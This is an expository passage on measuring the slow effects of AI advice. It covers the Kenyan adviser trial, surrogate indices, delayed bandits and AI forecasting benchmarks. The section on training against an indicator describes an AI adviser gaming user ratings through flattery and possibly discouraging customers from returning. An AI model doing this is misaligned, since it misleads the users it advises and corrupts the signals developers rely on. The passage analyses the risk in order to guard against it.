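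This explanation is plausible, but the appendix complicates it. In the control group, 55% of high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of low performers. The adviser therefore led low performers to mention them about as often as high performers without an adviser did. Discounts and advertising are unlikely to be harmful in themselves, so the explanation holds only if they suited the weaker businesses poorly. Otis and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they did not randomise which suggestions people followed.

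The researchers traced the advice as far as the owners' decisions. The adviser knew only what each owner typed, so they could remove most of the confounding by controlling for the words in the questions. After this adjustment, a word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in an owner's description of changes to the business if the adviser had used it in replies to that owner. Connecting a particular change to a particular profit or loss would have required another experiment.

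The comparison also depended on what other help people had. About 38% of the control group said before the trial that they used ChatGPT at least once a week, so some of them could get AI advice anyway. (The researchers' magazine account says that 80% of participants had never used a generative AI tool, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.)

A developer who retrained the adviser on its average effect would have found almost nothing to correct. The results for low performers reveal a problem but not which suggestions to change, because high performers received similar suggestions and may have benefited from them. The adviser might do better if it asked more questions about each business before giving advice, and a new trial could test that.

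Two months may also be too short. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit at first but gained later. By contrast, *Mentors or Teachers?* (Brooks, Donovan and Johnson, 2018) found that mentoring by experienced local business owners raised the profits of women running very small businesses in a Kenyan slum by 20% on average, but the effect was large at first and faded as the mentoring relationships ended. An early survey would have missed both the manufacturers' later gains and the fading of the mentoring effect.

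### Later trials in business

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 startups and told some of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The experiment lasted ten weeks, according to Buteau's summary, so some business outcomes respond quickly enough to measure within a few months. But the advice came from people, not from AI. The revenue gains were also largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average depended heavily on a few very successful companies.

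Customer service gives faster and more frequent results. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large field experiment at Alibaba, weaker workers gained the most from an AI assistant, especially in speed and in how customers perceived the service, which is the opposite of the pattern in Kenya. Otis and colleagues suggest that AI narrows performance gaps on well-defined tasks, where most of its suggestions are usable, and widens them when people must choose among suggestions of mixed quality.

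Other evidence fits this explanation less well. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists experiments in consulting, debating and telemarketing in which AI helped high performers more. Otis and colleagues, however, count the same consulting experiment among those in which AI helped weaker workers most.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found that students who practised with simulated AI colleagues wrote higher-scoring business plans than students with standard AI tools. The trial did not test whether the plans would have made money.

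Several trials closer to the Kenyan one are under way. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a study of 332 entrepreneurs, half of whom have access to an AI mentor for a year. The study runs until December 2027. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan to compare an AI assistant, business software, both and neither, with 150 firms in each group and a final survey in 2027. In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action is helping to test voice training and an AI chatbot with 1,200 business owners.

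These trials last longer than the Kenyan one, but two of them have smaller groups. By the simple rule, the smallest effect the Ugandan trial can reliably detect is about 0.31 standard deviations, and for a comparison of two groups in Indonesia it is about 0.33. Repeated surveys may make smaller effects detectable. Even so, a null result would not rule out the modest gains that most business training produces. Developers may also have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

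### Later trials in government

Trials of AI in government have mostly measured officials' work rather than the results of public policies. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial in which 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland did a document-comprehension task and a data-analysis task. A UK government press release about AI tools in the civil service emphasises the time they save.

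A trial in Sri Lanka, running from September 2026 to September 2027, comes closer to public-policy advice. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* describes giving officials an AI system that finds and summarises government documents and evaluations of aid programmes. The trial's main outcomes are the officials' attitudes to evidence, their views of AI tools, their reported practice and their use of the system (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). Even if all of these improve, the trial will not show whether the officials chose better public policies.

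### Withholding access or encouraging its use

The Kenyan trial used a *randomised holdout*, in which a randomly chosen group goes without the AI system. This method estimates the average effect of having access, even if researchers don't know why people seek advice. It works best when results are fast and plentiful. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025), for example, reports experiments that measured short-term sales with millions of shoppers and products on an online retail platform.

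For slow outcomes, the holdout group has to go without the system for the whole delay, which is hard to sustain. In the registered trial *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, the control group gets access to the AI course after six months, and the clean comparison ends then. People in a holdout group can also find another AI adviser. If many do, the trial measures only the difference between two products.

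When a developer can't deny anyone access, it can use *randomised encouragement*, for example by sending reminders to a random half of its customers. The effect of following the advice is then:

difference in average outcome / difference in the share who follow the advice

Suppose reminders raise the share of customers who follow the advice from 20% to 50%, and average profit rises by 0.03 standard deviations. The estimated effect of following the advice is 0.03/0.30, or 0.1 standard deviations. This is the effect for customers who followed the advice because of the reminder, and it may differ for those who would always or never follow it. The estimate is also correct only if reminders affect profit solely through the advice. If a reminder also prompts an owner to check her accounts and cancel a wasteful contract, the saving is wrongly counted as an effect of the advice.

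Dividing by 0.30 corrects the size of the estimate but also magnifies the random error, so the trial still needs about 17,800 customers per group.

### Learning from old records

A developer can sometimes estimate how a new policy would have performed from the records of an old one. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The system must choose its recommendations partly at random and record the probability of each choice. The simplest estimate gives each recorded result a weight and takes the average:

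weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the old model recommended a discount in 90% of cases and a loyalty scheme in 10%, regardless of the customer. To evaluate a policy that always recommends the loyalty scheme, a developer gives the loyalty-scheme records a weight of 10 and the discount records a weight of zero. About 1,000 of every 10,000 records remain useful. The developer can evaluate a new model this way using results that arrived after the old one was retired.

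The method gives no information about recommendations the old system never made. It also becomes unreliable when a project involves many decisions, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old system to make each of ten recorded choices, that project gets a weight of 1,024 and can dominate the average.

Language models rarely write the same advice twice, so the developer has to group the advice into categories such as "cut prices". This assumes that differences within a category don't matter, though in Kenya they may have mattered a great deal.

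### Evaluating a single public policy

When a country adopts a national tax, researchers can't observe what would have happened there without it. They can instead compare the country with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other places chosen so that it followed the same path as the country before the tax. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method in 2010 to study California's tobacco-control programme, which voters approved in 1988. They built a synthetic California from states without such a programme and estimated that by 2000 the programme had reduced annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other states, as if that state had adopted the programme, and found no gap between actual and synthetic sales as unusual as California's.

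The method needs a long record from before the policy change and comparison places that did not adopt the policy. If many governments follow the same AI system's advice at once, few such places remain. A recession that hits only the adopting country would also appear as an effect of the policy.

Even a perfect synthetic control estimates the effect of the policy, not of the advice. If the government would have introduced the tax anyway, the advice had no effect, however well or badly the tax worked. Officials could help separate the two effects by recording what they intend to do before they consult the system.

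### Credit assignment over many decisions

An AI system that manages a project for a year may make hundreds of decisions before the final result arrives. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to that result. The simplest form of reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of every action in the project according to the same final reward. Over enough projects, good actions appear more often in the successful ones, and the effects of luck average out.

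The number of projects needed to detect the effect of one decision grows with the number of decisions that follow it. Suppose a good first decision adds $1,000 to the final profit, and each later decision adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of $1,000. With one later decision, the effect is one standard deviation, and the system needs about 16 projects for each option. With 100 later decisions, the variance is 100 times as large, so the standard deviation is $10,000. The effect is then only 0.1 standard deviations, and the system needs about 1,600 projects for each option. If the later decisions build on one another, the variance can grow faster.

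*Return redistribution* is a method for moving the reward closer to the actions responsible for it. In *RUDDER* (2019), Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the final return from the sequence of events so far. The reward for each action is the change in the prediction after that action. Suppose the network predicts a profit of $20,000 at the start of a project, $50,000 after the choice of product and $45,000 after the hiring of staff, and the final profit is $60,000. The product choice gets $30,000, the hiring gets −$5,000, and the later steps share the remaining $15,000. RUDDER learned faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and improved scores in some Atari games.

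A game can supply thousands of complete episodes, but a company may finish only a few projects a year. The network can also repeat the confounding in its data. If the system usually hired staff during booms and the records don't mention the booms, the network will credit hiring with the booms' effects.

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, works backwards from the result. It compares the probability of an action given the eventual outcome with its original probability:

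probability of the action, given the outcome / original probability of the action

Suppose the adviser recommends expansion to half of all furniture companies in a similar position. If half of the companies that later failed had received that recommendation, the ratio is 1. Failure was no more common after the recommendation than on average, so the recommendation gets no blame. If 80% of the failed companies had received it, the ratio is 1.6 (80% divided by 50%), so failure was 1.6 times as likely after the recommendation as on average.

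This method accounts for a recession that would have ruined the companies whatever advice they received. But the system has to learn the hindsight probabilities from many completed cases, and it needs enough information about each company's starting position to compare similar companies. Neither method can learn from a project until someone has observed how similar projects end.

### Judging a decision by its luck

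People often judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon decided to perform a risky heart operation. People rated the decision more highly when told the patient had survived than when told he had died, although the surgeon knew the same facts and odds in both versions.

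An outcome is useful evidence when the evaluator doesn't know the odds. If several shops opened on an adviser's recommendation fail, the adviser may be overestimating demand. But one result shouldn't outweigh good information about the risks. Suppose an investment has an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing the same amount. It gains $60,000 on average, but an evaluator who looks only at the result will mark the recommendation as bad one time in five.

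If a system makes thousands of such recommendations and their results are independent, training on the results will still favour the investment, because the gains outnumber the losses. But results are not independent in a recession, which affects many companies at once. If the training data includes the furniture company and a thousand others that failed after expanding just before the same recession, their bad luck will not average out, and the system may learn to advise against expansion in ordinary years as well.

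## Can leading indicators replace slow outcomes?

A company that doesn't want to wait two years for a result can predict it from an earlier measure, called a *leading indicator* or, in statistics, a surrogate. Doctors use tumour size to predict survival, and a shop might use the number of repeat customers in the first quarter to predict two-year profit. If the prediction is good enough, a developer can retrain an AI system after three months instead of two years.

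A leading indicator can replace a slow outcome only if it predicts how the outcome will change when someone intervenes. Many indicators that correlate strongly with an outcome don't predict this.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when an early measure S can stand in for a late outcome Y in judging an action. Among cases with the same S and the same background information X, such as a company's size and past profits, the distribution of Y must be the same whether or not the action was taken. For the shop, this means that an analyst who already knows how many repeat customers it has, along with its background, could not improve a profit forecast by learning whether it had followed the AI system's advice.

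*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this criterion as the basis for a method. The method combines a new experiment, where Y is not yet known, with old records that contain S, X and Y but need not show who received the action.

1. In the old records, estimate E[Y|S, X], the average outcome for cases with a given S and X. This is the *surrogate index*.
2. Calculate the index for every case in the new experiment.
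3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

If the relationship is linear, the analyst can predict the effect by multiplying. Suppose each extra repeat customer in the old records is associated with $200 more profit over two years, and the advice brings in 30 more repeat customers. The predicted effect is $6,000 more profit over two years. With several indicators, the analyst does this for each one and adds the results.

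The method rests on three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be alike after allowing for X, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's criterion must hold. The link between S and Y must also be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. The World Bank's Development Impact blog gives an example where comparability is doubtful, in which researchers measure how job training affects early employment in Guatemala and then use Mexican records to predict later employment. Researchers cannot test the assumptions with the two datasets, because neither contains both the action and the late outcome.

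### Predicting nine years from 18 months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had nine years of records on both groups. Over that time, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

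Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They used old records from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Employment effect so far, in points | Effect predicted by the index, in points |
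|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so the simple method's estimates were far too high for years. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true employment effect and about $10 of the true earnings effect.

But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the true long-term effect. After two quarters, the index gave about half that effect with a standard error of just 0.3 points, so an analyst would have been confident in a wrong estimate. When they checked the assumptions against the full data, Prentice's criterion roughly held at six quarters, but comparability did not. Among people with the same early record, later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere. A constant gap like this cancels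 out when the control group's outcome is subtracted from the treated group's, which may be why the six-quarter estimate was still accurate.

Most of the estimate's precision also comes from the assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any employment effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. It would help most with decisions about familiar kinds of intervention, such as another job-training programme.

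*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied a surrogate index to revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But a targeting policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. So the same early data can be nearly useless unless someone has first worked out how they relate to the later result.

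### Heart drugs that improved the indicator

Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that this risk made the extra beats look like an excellent target for treatment. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats also prevented deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo, and stopped early after following them for an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times the risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9). According to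 *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a second trial tested another drug of this kind and stopped in 1992, again because more of the treated patients died.

The extra beats really did go away. But the drugs could also provoke dangerous rhythms of their own, and counting extra beats did not capture this. The full effect of a treatment is:

effect on Y = effect that passes through S + effect by every other route

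Suppose, for illustration, that suppressing extra beats saves 10 lives per 1,000 patients and the drug's other effects kill 40. The indicator would show a benefit, but 30 more patients per 1,000 would die. Prentice's criterion fails because, among patients with equally few extra beats, those on the drug are more likely to die.

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the indicator but worsens the outcome. It can occur even without a side effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an index can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the indicator, if something unobserved influences both. For example, people with a lot of free time may listen to more music and also keep their subscriptions longer. If a music service gets everyone to listen more, the old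 records predict longer subscriptions, but nobody has gained any free time. If heavy listening makes people tire of the service, subscriptions will get shorter.

Averages can mislead too. Suppose a discount leads each of 90 bargain hunters to visit a shop 10 more times and each of 10 loyal customers to visit 20 fewer times. The bargain hunters' visits earn the shop nothing, and the loyal customers' visits earn $5 each. Total visits rise by 700 and profit falls by $1,000. In this case, an analyst with enough background information to tell the two groups apart would predict the loss.

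### How often do early results mislead online companies?

Large online platforms have the most practical experience with using leading indicators in place of slow outcomes. They run thousands of experiments a year, each usually lasting a few weeks, but they care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, along with the published evidence.

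The experts mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The size of an effect is less stable. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first but by 2.5% in the long run. At Pandora, a radio service, the effects of extra advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

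The experts also thought that it is often hard to find a better indicator than an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's daily users. This is compatible with that method's poor results on the job-training data, because platforms mostly want to know whether to launch a change, and the method got the direction of the effect right in Riverside too. It got the size wrong, which matters when a developer has to weigh a benefit against a drawback or choose between two good options.

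Sigerson and colleagues do list reversals, and several involve the quality of what users see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking | Activity was higher by most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
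| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |

For ordinary product changes, this is good evidence that early measures usually predict the direction of later results. It is weaker evidence for AI advice, because the reversals are concentrated among changes to output quality, and an adviser that learns to flatter or oversimplify is making that kind of change. Two months is also short compared with the life of a business strategy, and the later results measure use or revenue, which may not reflect what is good for users. Companies tend to stop experiments that look bad early, so they have less evidence about whether bad early results last. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

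### Bandits with early signals

Learning theorists have studied how much an early signal can help when feedback is delayed. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) considers a learner that takes an action, sees a signal at once and receives the reward much later. In the paper's example, a service recommends a book, sees whether the user downloads it and learns only later whether the user reads it. The chance of a download keeps changing as books go in and out of fashion, but the chance that someone who has downloaded the book will read it stays the same.

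That stable link makes learning possible. In the earlier example, a company had two advertising strategies, and a coin toss every 30 days decided which one lost money. With results a year late, the company expected to lose 1,825ρ over ten years. If the losing strategy always brings in few customer enquiries, and the company sees the enquiries every evening, it can do much better. It still needs the first year to learn that few enquiries mean a loss, and it expects to lose about 183ρ in that time. After that it can switch the day after each change, which brings its total expected loss over the ten years to about 240ρ.

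Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when such signals help in the worst case. If the link between signal and loss can change arbitrarily, regret grows at the same rate as without any signals, about ρ√((K + d)T). If the link is fixed and there are m possible signals, the rate is about:

ρ√((K + min(m, d))T)

Signals therefore help when there are fewer of them than rounds of delay. With two actions, five signals, a 365-day delay and ten years of daily decisions, the formula falls from about 1,160ρ to 160ρ. In practice the gain would take longer to arrive, because the algorithm of Esposito and colleagues uses a signal only after receiving d results for it. Until then it waits for the real losses, which can happen in as many as 2md rounds, or all ten years in this example. A company with good historical records could estimate the link between signals and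 losses before it starts.

### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify has put this idea into practice. It wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing weeks later, so it measured success by the number of days a user listened to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A new show therefore had no complete results for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to learn from users' listening so far, before the 60 days were over. A longer paper with the same main title (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extended the method.

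The method first learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. For a new show, it starts with a broad estimate of the 60-day total and narrows it as each day's data arrives. It uses *Thompson sampling*, which picks each show with the probability that it is the best given the evidence so far. The regret bound of Zhang and colleagues is multiplied by e^(−I), where I measures how much information the incomplete records give about a show's true average. One unit of information cuts the bound to 37% of what it would otherwise be, and two units cut it to 14%.

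Zhang and colleagues simulated the choice among 200 shows using real listening records. An algorithm that used only whether listeners came back on the second day made poor choices throughout. One that waited for full results did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The new method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical algorithm given all 60 days of results immediately. When they removed what the new method had learned from older shows, it did no better than the algorithm that waited.

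Spotify then ran a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. Both groups got recommendations based on predicted 60-day listening, but only the treatment group's predictions used incomplete records. For recently released shows, the treatment raised 60-day listening per recommendation seen by more than 50%. Across all shows, it raised the number of active listening days by 7%. Users discovered slightly fewer new shows, so anyone judging the treatment by an early count of discoveries would have considered it a small failure.

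The live experiment left out Thompson sampling, so it supports the prediction method more than the full algorithm. Spotify also had unusually good conditions, with 8.77 million listening records in the research data alone and new podcasts that resembled old ones. A company that had entered only twelve markets could not estimate much from them. A day of listening is also part of the 60-day total, so the early data was almost certain to be relevant, whereas a manager's first impression of a strategy is not part of its eventual profit.

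### When training targets the indicator

An indicator that works well for judging actions can stop working once a system trains on it. Suppose a company's old records show that each extra unit of rating for a piece of advice went with 100 more points of value to the customer a year later, because customers gave higher ratings to more useful advice. The AI system can raise its ratings in two ways. Better research raises them by 0.05, for a predicted gain of 5 points and a real gain of 5. Flattery raises them by 0.1, for a predicted gain of 10 points but no real gain, so training on the prediction favours flattery.

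The old estimate was correct for the old advice. Training then raised ratings in a way that was rare in the records, which broke the link between ratings and outcomes. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but stop predicting them when someone introduces clickbait. In a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, a participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 without raising it on day 60.

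Choosing the highest score does limited harm if the indicator's errors are random. Suppose a developer picks the best of 100 candidate policies whose true values have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the indicator adds independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The winner will look about 35 points better than average but will actually be about 18 points better. A perfect indicator would have picked one about 25 points better, so the imperfect indicator still gives most of the possible gain. The ratings example is worse because the error is not random. The system can produce more of it, and each round of training on early scores makes it more common.

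The main difference between an AI adviser and the bandit models is that a language model writes the text that people rate, so it can change what a high rating means. In the bandit models, choosing another podcast does not change what a day of listening means.

### Protecting an indicator

With a single indicator, re-estimating its link to real value as results come in rescales every prediction but doesn't change their ranking, unless the estimate falls to zero. Suppose the system adopts both better research and flattery, and ratings rise by 0.15 and real value by 5 points. The company now estimates that a unit of rating is worth about 33 points. It no longer overestimates the value of the combined change, but it still predicts twice as much from flattery as from research.

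To change the ranking, the company needs a second indicator that distinguishes research from flattery, such as how often customers come back with the same problem, since only research reduces that. But the system may then learn to discourage customers from coming back at all. Athey and colleagues recommend using several indicators for a similar reason, since combining clicks with time spent on a website removes some of the bias from clickbait. Workshop participants, however, distrusted complex indices because people can't tell whether to believe an index if they can't see why it changed.

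Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an index requires at least a few long experiments. Drug regulators apply a similar rule when they approve a drug on early evidence and require further trials. Each check takes as long as the outcome takes to appear. If results take 540 days and the developer retrains every 30 days, the developer will have retrained the system 18 times by the time the first check on the original version is complete. A check on one kind of change may provide little evidence about another. An index estimated purely from experiments also needs at least as many long experiments as it has indicators.

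Past experiments can also make an indicator look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its early and late results will be higher, even if the treatment had no effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that early and late "effects" are strongly related even in fake experiments made by shuffling users at random. One solution is to split each experiment's users in half and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, so that the same users don't influence both measurements.

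A developer can also withhold some indicators from training and use them only as a check. If ratings rise by 0.1 while customers return with the same problems as often as before, something other than better advice probably raised the ratings, and the developer can learn this within weeks. The check is much weaker if the withheld indicator also responds to flattery, as a customer satisfaction survey probably would.

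Checking policies against a withheld indicator also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a useless policy has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. If the developer tries 20 such policies and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. By choosing policies according to the withheld indicator, the developer starts to optimise for it, even without training on it.

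## Can forecasts and simulations replace slow outcomes?

A forecast is available on the day of the decision, while a leading indicator may take a few weeks or longer to appear. A developer could have one AI system propose strategies and another forecast their results, then use the forecasts as the reward. If the forecaster gives a strategy a 60% chance of earning $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $500,000, the reward is the expected profit of $400,000, and the developer can retrain the system that proposed it that night.

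Companies already buy forecasts like these. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. Even a rough forecast can be useful. In the earlier comparison of actions A and B, an evaluator who expected only a fifth of A's later losses would still have ranked B higher.

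### Scoring a forecaster

To train a forecaster, a developer needs a score that rewards the forecaster for giving its true estimate. Statisticians call this a *proper scoring rule*. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

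Suppose a forecaster believes a product has a 70% chance of success. If it says 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it says 100%, its expected score is 0.30. For a true probability q and a forecast p, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is smallest when p equals q. The difference has to be squared because training on the absolute difference would teach the forecaster to exaggerate. When the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% would get an average penalty of 0.42, and a forecast of 100% only 0.30.

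A forecaster can practise on any question with a known answer, so it doesn't have to wait for the results of the adviser's own strategies. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which combines 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, describes several small models that improved this way. One of them, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on questions held back from its training, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B without such training. Practice questions also take little work to produce. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 questions about real events and to find the answers several months later.

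### Tests on past events

The quickest way to test a forecasting model is to ask about an event that has already happened, but the model may have access to the answer. It may have read about the event during training, or its search tool may return an article written afterward. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know something.

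According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, start-ups can wipe a bot's memory by giving it a snapshot of old data and running it again on a past question. The snapshot controls what the bot reads, but the underlying model may still have learned the answer in training. A developer who trains on such questions may therefore be rewarding the model for recalling answers rather than forecasting them.

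*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower scores are better). Without a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't get, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on other questions, described in the same paper, did not reproduce the result.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested their system on questions published after the models' training data ended, which made it less likely that the models had already seen the answers. Questions about events that haven't happened yet are safer still, but researchers have to wait for the answers. Testing a current model's two-year forecasts this way takes two years, and by then its developer will probably have replaced the model.

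### Accuracy over weeks and months

Most live tests compare AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. ForecastBench has questions about economic and other data series and about events on prediction markets. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model's Brier score as 0.101 and the superforecasters' as 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the first time, one system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the prediction-market questions.

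Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledges that the statistical adjustment linking the two grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *The copier line* points out another weakness in the human baseline, which includes only 57 resolved market questions.

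Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where zero means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot by total score. That September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants.

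Individual contests are noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a simulation in which a noticeably worse forecaster beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. But the 2026 results point in the same direction, and together they are good evidence that the best AI systems are at least nearly as good as skilled people at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months. All the spring Metaculus questions resolved by the end of May, less than five months after the tournament began.

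Some of this accuracy may also come from copying market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost no information to the prediction-market price. Superforecasters added much more in the one round with human data. A model helping a company choose between two private strategies would have no market price to copy.

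### Forecasts over years

Forecasts are usually less accurate the further ahead they look. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. The superforecasters' accuracy still declined with time.

Questions that resolve quickly may reward a habit that works badly over longer periods. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Suppose a market has a 3% chance each month of changing enough to ruin a strategy. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 97% of the time over one month but only 48% over two years. One-month questions barely distinguish this forecaster from one who understands what causes markets to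 change.

Research on long-range forecasts offers little direct evidence that AI systems can predict slow outcomes well. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examines expert judgement of political variables that change slowly, whereas a business can face faster changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, identifies only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts. That study tested people, so it doesn't show how well AI systems would forecast.

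Forecasters can also make the same mistake for years. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. One explanation is that questions about AI are closely related, so many wrong answers may amount to one large mistake. If so, the error is systematic, and training on the forecasts would not average it out.

### Forecasting the effect of a decision

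To compare strategies, a forecaster has to predict what will happen if the company chooses each one. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

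A good overall Brier score is weak evidence of this ability, because a forecaster could match superforecasters on a benchmark and still be unable to tell which of two strategies is better. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of success under one strategy and 50% under the other. A forecaster who knows this has an expected score of 0.2450, averaged over the two strategies. A forecaster who can't tell the strategies apart and says 55% for both has an expected score of 0.2475. The difference is 0.0025, an eighth of the gap between the best model and superforecasters in October 2025.

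Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the owner of a furniture company will open a second shop only if a hotel chain promises a large order. A forecaster asked how the company will do if it expands should predict a good year, because expansion would mean the order had come in. But the second shop might still lose money. The forecast combines the effect of opening the shop with the effect of the order that prompted it, which is the same confounding that affects comparisons of past results.

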